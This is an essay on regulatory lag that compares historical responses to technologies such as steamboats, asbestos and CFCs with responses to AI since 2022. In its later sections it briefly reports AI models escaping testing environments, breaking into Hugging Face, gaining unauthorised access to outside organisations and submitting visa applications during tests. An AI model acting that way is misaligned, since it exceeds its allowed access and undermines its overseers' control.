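1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

The rest of the time would go to work such as deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to release it. The researchers didn't measure how the time was divided, and 180% is the top of their range, so 36% is only an illustration of how AI can be very good at one part of a job without making the whole job much faster.

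AI's effect on the whole economy is still small. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI rather than using it. Furman called the signs that AI had made workers more productive "debatable and not large". This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations need years to reorganise around a new technology, but economists would also expect small effects this early if AI were about to change the economy quickly.

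### Attackers don't need approval

Attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. If that process is what slows the spread of AI, it should spread faster among attackers than among companies, and events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that it did.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap, freely available models, or with illegally resold access to better ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That was more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month.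 Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but they don't know how many.

The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In that sense defenders were slow adopters too, since many organisations hadn't put existing protections in place.

AI also helps defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

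A steady 1.4% share of 100,000 flaws is about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Defenders therefore have at least twice as many urgent repairs to make, and must identify them among twice as many reports.

Some institutions have kept up. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any full year before. But Microsoft has a large staff and can send updates directly to its customers, while many other programs depend on a few volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.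 The true share could be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the list. Even so, AI has made it much faster to find flaws than to repair them.

Cybersecurity is therefore an important exception to the claim that adoption is slow. Companies can usually restore their systems after an attack, so this exception doesn't show that institutions have already failed by the corrective standard. But companies can't make stolen medical records secret again, and an attack on a hospital can kill patients.

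### How many years institutions have

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by more than 20 years. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Todd, extrapolated from trends and limited to AI research, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and has plausibly almost fully automated it by the end of that year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

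The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 and about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Outperforming most professionals is easier than matching the best experts, so the panel disagrees with Patel by more than the gap between their dates.

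The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its findings about Anthropic and before many of the advances that changed Patel's mind. Some members might give earlier dates now, as Cotra did within two months. But the shortest forecasts rely heavily on progress in AI research and mathematics, where results are often easy to check. The weak results on judgment and Naam's evidence about real work give good reason to doubt that AI will master every profession as quickly.

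If Patel is right, a parliament that takes three years to pass a major law has time to pass about one before AI matches the best experts. If the median expert is right, it has time to pass seven or eight, and can use the later laws to correct any mistakes in the first.

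## How long earlier technologies waited for regulation

Most of the delay in regulating earlier technologies came before lawmakers agreed to act. Once they have agreed, a parliament may need only three years to pass a major law. Americans drove cars for about 70 years before Congress required manufacturers to make them safer. Britain banned asbestos a century after a factory inspector first reported that the dust damaged workers' lungs. But governments dealt with some other technologies within two or three years.

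### Where the clock starts and stops

We can start timing the wait for regulation when someone invents a technology, when many people begin to use it, or when someone first recognises that it does harm. We can stop when a legislature passes a law, when officials begin to enforce it, or when the harm declines. These choices can change the answer by decades.

Kolacz and Quintavalla's *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* measures the wait for regulation from when a technology begins to cause problems for society, because an invention alone is no reason to change the law. For example, the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 carried one man 37 metres, and there was not yet any need to license pilots.

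The length of the wait also depends on which law we count. Kolacz and Quintavalla mention the printing press, which appeared in Europe around 1439. Apart from an early form of copyright in Venice, copyright law didn't arrive until Britain's Statute of Anne in 1710, about 270 years later. But censorship came after about 50 years, when the pope ordered printers in 1487 to submit their books for approval.

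Some harms need no new law. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general rules on negligence, fraud and contracts already cover most of what new technologies do, and that laws written for one technology tend to become outdated and protect established companies. This is convincing for fraud, which is illegal whatever tools the criminal uses. But a lawsuit helps only if the victim can prove who caused the harm and the defendant can pay. American steamboat passengers could sue after an explosion, but few did, partly because many owners had little money (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

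Liu proposes measuring several delays separately, including how long reports of harm take to arrive and how long institutions then take to respond. This would show whether a government was slow because it didn't know about a problem or because it knew and did nothing.

In the table below, the shortest lag is the time from the first known death or warning to the first rule written for the technology. The longest lag is the time from first use to the date a stronger rule took effect.

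| Technology | First use | First known death or warning | First specific rule | Stronger rule in effect | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1807 | 1816 | 1838 (inspections) | 1853 (pressure tests) | 22 to 46 |
| Cars (US) | 1893 | 1899 | 1901 (state speed limit) | 1968 (vehicle standards) | 2 to 75 |
| Aircraft (US) | 1903 | 1908 | 1911 (state law) | 1926 (federal licensing) | 3 to 23 |
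| Medicines (US) | Ancient | Ancient | 1906 (honest labels) | 1938 (safety checks before sale) | No clear start |
| Asbestos (UK) | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 (dust control) | 1999 (ban) | 33 to 120 |
| Nuclear energy (US) | 1942 | 1945 | 1946 (state control) | 1975 (separate regulator) | 1 to 33 |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973 | 1974 | 1976 (laboratory guidelines) | None | 2 to 3 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | About 1930 | 1974 | 1978 (US ban on most sprays) | 1989 (treaty) | 4 to 59 |

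Connecticut limited the speed of cars two years after a taxi killed a man in New York, but carmakers had no federal safety standards to meet until 1968. People can therefore cite cars as evidence that regulation comes quickly, after two years, or slowly, after 75.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats made travel on the Mississippi and its tributaries much faster, but their boilers sometimes exploded. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848.

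Congress reacted to individual disasters more than to this growing total. After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, a bill to investigate banning high-pressure boilers did not pass. After another killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, the government paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, whose researchers blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that boilers exploded because the water in them turned into hydrogen, but few people who worked on the rivers read their report.

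In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* says 117 of more than 300 passengers survived, which implies over 180 deaths. Congress passed the first federal safety law less than three months later.

The law required an inspection every six months but didn't specify what inspectors should check. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was the inspector's only income from the job, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. A much stronger law in 1852 created a government inspection service, licensed engineers and pilots, and required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

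Langlois and colleagues estimated how many miles passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, which makes it possible to compare death rates before and after each law:

| Period | Deaths in explosions | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years to 1838 | 735 | 0.25 |
| Eight years after the 1838 law | 502 | 0.07 |
| Eight years to 1852 | 1,191 | 0.10 |
| Eight years after the 1852 law | 578 | 0.03 |

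The death rate fell by just over 70% after each law, but steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s, thanks to better machinery and probably better management. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, they found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. That law looks effective mainly because 1838 was an exceptionally bad year. Legislatures often act after such years, and the years that follow are usually better regardless of the law.

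The 1852 law reduced steamboat explosions. Between 1853 and 1860, explosions per mile were about 63% below the earlier trend. The gap shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, so better technology would probably have prevented many of the later explosions even without the law. A supporter boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passengers had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months. That is roughly consistent with the ten deaths, including any crew, that the data imply for all of 1853.

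Safety devices that spread just before the law, such as a pump that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was stopped, may explain some of the drop. But Langlois and colleagues tested for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850 and didn't find one. If we count to the first law that measurably reduced harm, steamboat regulation took 37 years from the first deadly explosions, not 22.

### Cars

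When President Lyndon Johnson signed the first federal car safety law in September 1966, he said that more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century, nearly three times as many as had died in all the country's wars (quoted in *This Day In History*). Few of those deaths made national news, because they usually happened one or two at a time.

Governments had licensed drivers, set speed limits and improved roads, but mostly left the design of cars to manufacturers. That changed after the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) and General Motors had to apologise for hiring detectives to investigate him.

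Once Congress acted, the rules came quickly. Officials had less than five months to issue the first standards and, according to *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, had to base them on existing standards, such as those of the Society of Automotive Engineers. Much of the technical work was already done, so the long delay was mainly political.

Driving had become much safer before the federal law of 1966. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* reports that the death rate fell from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997. The rate was about 5.5 in 1966, so it fell by 69% before the law and by another 69% afterwards. The yearly decline rose from about 3% to nearly 4%. The new standards may explain some of the faster decline, but so may better emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving.

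Deaths per mile are only one measure of harm. An American had almost the same chance of dying in traffic in 1997 as in 1921, according to PBS, because people drove so much more. A technology can become safer per use and still kill more people if its use grows fast enough.

### Aircraft

Britain passed its main air navigation law in 1920, Soviet Russia issued its first aviation decree in 1921, and the United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. These measures came 17, 18 and 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. But Britain had let ministers ban flights over particular places as early as 1911, and its 1920 law came only about a year after daily passenger flights between London and Paris began in 1919.

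All three countries had similar aircraft, so the difference between them was mostly political. Some Americans distrusted federal regulation or wanted to leave regulation to the states, even though the stunt pilots who toured the country after the First World War often had accidents.

Unusually, the aviation industry itself asked for regulation, because it wanted passengers and people who were afraid of flying wouldn't buy tickets. *exploring known unknowns in the ai regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that aviation leaders thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential until the federal government made flying safer.

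The United States improved its system only after further disasters. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits regulation and international safety rules with contributing to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts also contributed, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from each.

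### Medicines

We can measure how long Congress took to respond to particular disasters involving medicines, but not the lag from the invention of medicines, because people have always taken them.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and adulterated products, but it didn't require companies to test their medicines. In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so officials had to seize the syrup for its false label. The company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

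Congress had been debating a stronger law since 1933 and passed one in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe before selling it.

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act largely protected Americans from thalidomide, which a West German company began selling in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe physical abnormalities. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence and never approved the drug, so the country had very few cases. Congress still tightened the law in 1962, within a year of thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany, and required companies to prove that their medicines worked.

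Members of Congress already had a bill before each of the disasters that led to the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962. A disaster can give politicians a reason to vote for a law, but someone must first work out what it should require.

The 1938 law also made companies wait for approval before selling a medicine. Patients could previously be exposed to a dangerous medicine until the government acted, but now they sometimes wait too long for one that would help them.

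### Three faster responses

#### Nuclear energy

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and passed the Atomic Energy Act a year later. The law gave a civilian commission control over nuclear materials and reactors, and private companies couldn't own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. Congress could act quickly in 1946 because the government already owned the whole industry, and lawmakers only had to decide which part of the government should run it.

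The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) note that many people came to think the commission had worked badly because it faced too little outside scrutiny. Congress eventually split up the commission, and a separate regulator opened in 1975. Even so, they found that two decades of American nuclear power had caused no significant harm to public health. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 exposed people living within 50 miles to an average radiation dose of less than 1% of what they received from natural sources in a year.

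Governments proposed international control of nuclear weapons within a year of the first bombs but didn't agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. By then five countries had nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that governments seriously considered some radical plans in those early years but that most failed.

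An early agreement doesn't guarantee control. Many governments promised in 1899 not to use shells that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released poison gas from cylinders instead, and both sides soon used gas shells as well.

#### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 American scientists combined DNA from different organisms and copied it inside bacteria. Some biologists worried that this could create new diseases, and in 1974 a group of them called for a pause on the riskiest experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) reports that laboratories around the world later adopted these containment procedures.

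The scientists had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants that they could lose if they broke the rules. The LessWrong post adds that researchers feared lawsuits and knew that Congress was considering a law, which made self-regulation more attractive. The scientists left biological weapons out of the discussion, and the Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA in its secret weapons programme.

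Morone and Woodhouse knew of no health problems from thousands of these experiments. This doesn't prove that the guidelines worked, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. If the guidelines were stricter than necessary, that was easy to correct, and the authorities began to relax them within a few years.

#### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and it took effect in 1989.

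Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, resisted regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. It also helped that the Montreal Protocol, unusually, lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new agreement. In 1987 they agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 to stop using them altogether.

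The response to CFCs was fast only if measured from 1974. By then people had been releasing them for more than 40 years, and the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until about 2066.

### What made some responses faster

Sudden disasters help bring about regulation. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought shocking accidents close to home moved legislators more than the total losses from accidents did. But disasters are not necessary for regulation, nor are they always enough to bring it quickly. Recombinant DNA research had guidelines before anyone was hurt, and Congress took 14 years to follow its weak steamboat law with a strong one, despite many explosions.

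Industries with only a few producers were not always easier to regulate. Nuclear energy and CFCs were, because officials knew whom to regulate. But three companies made most American cars and a few large companies dominated the British asbestos industry, and neither industry was easy to regulate. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found in the 1950s that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, the company's directors tried to stop him from publishing.

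Producers' potential gains from regulation seem to matter more than the number of producers. DuPont could sell substitutes, and airlines needed passengers to trust them. Even the western steamboat owners wanted a new inspection system in 1852, partly because the government would pay for it. Asbestos companies had no comparable reason to support strict rules. The most capable AI models are also built by a few very large companies, which are easy to find, but we can't infer from their number whether they will support regulation or resist it.

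Industry support can bring regulation sooner without making it better, because companies that support regulation may also try to shape it in their favour. Dickinson warns that large technology companies can use complicated rules to keep out smaller competitors.

An existing agency with the right powers can act much faster than a legislature. After the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took five weeks to approve new circuit breakers. If the share price of certain large companies moved by 10% within five minutes, exchanges had to pause trading in those shares for five minutes. But the commission took until 2012 to order a database that would help it reconstruct such events, and brokers didn't begin reporting to the database until 2020.

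Governments also tend to act sooner when an invention resembles something they already regulate. If it seems entirely new, officials may spend years deciding who should regulate it.

These are hypotheses, because eight cases are too few to separate the effects of disasters, industry support and existing agencies, especially when several of them occur together.

### Whether lags have become shorter

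Kolacz and Quintavalla note a common belief that the law used to respond more slowly to new technology than it does now. Drones seem to support this belief. The United States required owners to register them in December 2015, about three years after cheap camera drones became popular. Licensing pilots took 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. A court struck down the drone rule for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it the same year. The Federal Aviation Administration already existed, so officials could adapt its system rather than build a new one.

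Some chemicals, by contrast, have waited decades for regulation. In 2024 the United States finalised its first national drinking water limits for PFAS, long-lasting substances often called "forever chemicals". Companies had made them since the 1940s, and a 1978 study had found one of them toxic to monkeys. The limits covered only six of the roughly 15,000 PFAS, according to Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024).

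The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, examined 1,109 chemical cases under European Union rules since 2007. Packaging Insights' *Broken chemical controls* (2022) reports the network's finding that officials take over a decade to ban hazardous chemicals from consumer products. The Green European Journal quotes a range from just over two years to more than 22. No case could have lasted 22 years entirely under the current system, which was only 15 years old when the study appeared. But even the shorter times are far longer than the three weeks officials have to allow a new chemical onto the market.

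Any apparent trend may also be an illusion, because we can measure a lag only after it ends. If half of all harmful technologies were regulated after five years and the other half after 40, whatever year they were introduced, the average lag for technologies from 1900 would be 22.5 years. For technologies from 2010, we could so far see only the five-year lags, so regulation would appear to have become more than four times as fast. A fair comparison would also count the technologies that are still unregulated.

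### Technologies missing from the record

People who study regulatory lags usually choose technologies that governments eventually regulated. They leave out harmful technologies that nobody has regulated, which makes governments look faster than they are. They also leave out harmless inventions that never needed a law and most dangers that someone prevented before they became well known.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is one of the best-known collections of slow responses to hazards. Its 14 case studies came from "a range of well-known hazards", according to the book version, *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century*. In most of them, an early warning turned out to be right. The cases help explain why people ignored warnings, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right or how long governments usually take to act on them.

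Dickinson's examples have the opposite bias. They include novels, comic books, films, radio and video games, all of which caused public alarm that now looks exaggerated. These cases alone would suggest that governments usually act too soon, rather than too late as asbestos and PFAS suggest. To find out which mistake is more common, researchers would have to list new technologies before knowing how they turn out, then follow all of them.

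The most serious bias in the historical record is that it includes only technologies humanity survived, because nobody would be left to study one that had killed everyone. Morone and Woodhouse asked in the 1980s why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They thought sensible precautions were at least part of the answer, but acknowledged that the country might simply have been lucky.

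### Why long lags were often survivable

Societies could wait decades for a good law on earlier technologies because each accident was local and the technology remained easy to change. A steamboat boiler explosion killed people on or near one boat, and everyone knew about it the same day. Builders could then change their designs, inspectors could check other boats, and the danger didn't grow while Congress argued.

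Morone and Woodhouse explain that this kind of trial and error fails when a mistake could affect the whole world, when its effects could be irreversible, or when there are too many possible dangers to watch. It also fails when the harm takes so long to appear that people keep repeating the mistake. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate.

Regulation of asbestos took even longer. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in *Late lessons*, describes how the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injuries from the dust in 1898. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. By 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain finally ordered a large study, which found lung disease in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years.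 In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

Those rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions before 1969. By then researchers had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears about 40 years after a person first breathes in the dust. A few months of exposure can be enough to cause it. Gee and Greenberg describe a London surgeon who had walked through hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation as a student and trainee, and who died of mesothelioma at 47.

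The long delay also made it hard to judge whether safety measures worked. Whenever researchers showed that asbestos had harmed workers, companies could reply that factories had become cleaner since those workers were exposed. Nobody could know whether the new conditions were safe until another 20 or 30 years had passed.

Suppose 1,000 people a year breathe in enough of a substance to kill them 40 years later. By the time the first of them die, 40,000 people have received a fatal dose. If regulatory lag is measured from the first death, a government that bans the substance that day has no lag, but the ban is too late to save any of those people. Around 2000, Gee and Greenberg cited an estimate that 250,000 people in the European Union would develop mesothelioma over the next 35 years, many of them because of asbestos dust they had already breathed in.

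A faulty self-driving car is more like a faulty boiler, because people notice the crash and engineers can repair the other cars. If a government bans an AI model after its weights are published, people can keep using their copies, so the model is more like asbestos.

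## How governments and AI companies have responded since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a year, Britain had opened an institute to test advanced AI, and President Joe Biden had ordered American developers to report their safety tests to the government. By comparison, Britain took 33 years to go from the first warning about asbestos to the first rule protecting workers from it. But Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and the British institute can't require companies to change anything.

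An announcement, such as a pledge or a draft law, obliges nobody to do anything. A binding rule applies from a set date, and enforcement begins when officials check whether people obey it and act if they don't. The table lists the main responses and how long after ChatGPT each became binding:

| Response | Announced | Binding from | Months after ChatGPT | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
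| US order to report safety tests | October 2023 | January 2024 | 14 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2022–2023 | August 2025 | 32 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California frontier law | 2025 | January 2026 | 37 | In force |
| EU ban on "nudifier" apps | 2026 | December 2026 | 48 | In force |
| New York frontier law | 2025 | January 2027 | 49 | Signed, not yet in force |
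| EU rules for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 60 | Postponed |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Not binding | – | Tests models by agreement |
| US review before release | June 2026 | Not binding | – | Voluntary |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Not binding | – | First deadline on December 31 |
| Manchester Compact | November 2026 | Not binding | – | Proposal |

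Many people began to use general-purpose AI with ChatGPT, but AI had already caused some harm by then. Some of these waits are much longer if measured from the first harm.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It planned to regulate AI according to how people use it, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants. Chatbots fitted this plan badly, because people use the same model to write poems, computer code and medical advice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

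According to the law firm Cooley, the EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, 39 months after it was proposed. It required almost nothing at first. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. Companies were supposed to be able to prove compliance by following technical standards, and in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026. The EU therefore postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The last of the rules will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

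The AI Act's high-risk rules cover a kind of harm that Europeans already knew about in 2021. Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that chose whom to investigate, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Act's rules for systems that help decide who receives public benefits will apply almost seven years later. The Dutch data protection authority acted sooner under an older law, fining the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

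The EU postponed its AI rules much faster than it wrote them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the changes on November 19, 2025, and they took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Legislators can evidently finish in eight months when they are amending an existing law and face a fixed deadline.

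The amendments also made parts of the Act stricter. They gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and banned AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, eleven months after a public outcry over people using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised pictures of women and children.

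National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendments for a broad pause in European regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed these requirements without correcting them. If so, the delay protects nobody, and companies will face the same problem in 2027.

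### How much AI changed in 39 months

A simple formula shows how much a growing technology changes while lawmakers work:

growth = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

The long-run doubling time for AI time horizons is about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown about 48-fold (2^(39/7)) over the 39 months it took to pass the AI Act. The recent doubling time is 3.6 months, which is a worse guide to 2021–2024. But if a similar law were begun now and took as long to pass, the horizon would grow about 1,800-fold (2^(39/3.6)) in that time, provided the recent pace lasted.

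Because the growth is exponential, halving the lag reduces the growth to its square root, so a law that took 19.5 months would face about 43-fold growth instead of 1,800-fold. During the eight months the EU took to amend its Act, the horizon would have grown 2.2-fold at the slower rate or 4.7-fold at the faster one.

These figures measure how much the regulated technology changed, not how much harm it did. A system that can complete tasks 48 times as long doesn't do 48 times as much harm, because harm depends on who uses the system, what they use it for and which safeguards they have. Some rules also keep working however capable the technology becomes. A requirement that employers check their recruitment software for discrimination works the same way whether the software has a time horizon of a minute or a week. Rules tied to technical details become outdated sooner. The AI Act, for example,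 presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it.

The change mattered in this case because legislators had to rewrite the AI Act during negotiations to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Being slow also had an advantage. If the EU had finished in 18 months, it would have passed the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, probably with much weaker rules for the models that now cause the most concern.

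### From powers to enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and reports that more than 30 companies received them.

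Two incidents that summer were the first serious test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission had publicly announced these requests by mid-October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

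It is unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, so the models in these incidents may have misbehaved at the stage with the fewest rules.

In September a European Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That power would be of little use once a developer had published a model's weights.

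In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. An open letter signed by researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

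Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of a fine doesn't show that enforcement is weak. The dependence on companies' own declarations is a more serious concern. The AI Office can ask questions within weeks, but it needs its own experts and tests to check whether the answers are true.

### Governments that test by invitation

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several other countries followed. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names put less emphasis on safety, but both institutes still test models. In December 2026 the British institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network.

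These institutes can discover a danger months before a legislature would, but they depend on companies for access to their models. In May 2026 CAISI made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for pre-release access, according to EY. If a developer refused, or ignored what the testers found, CAISI could not stop the release.

The American government had briefly gone further. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, but President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels. On June 2, Trump signed an order that invites companies to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land (2026) notes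 that the new policy closely resembles Biden's, except that the review is voluntary.

Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed signing a similar policy because he was concerned it could weaken America's lead in AI, according to Newsday (2026). Even so, the government responded within about two months of the model's launch. Outsiders can't easily judge the result. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework for the reviews.

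On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments and no dates. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, questioned how anyone would enforce it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that a government task force took charge of the accord, and that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

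The task force and the companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance.

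The dates make it easier to see whether the companies have kept their promises, but the promises are still voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline, so a company could hire one on December 31 and wait years for a report.

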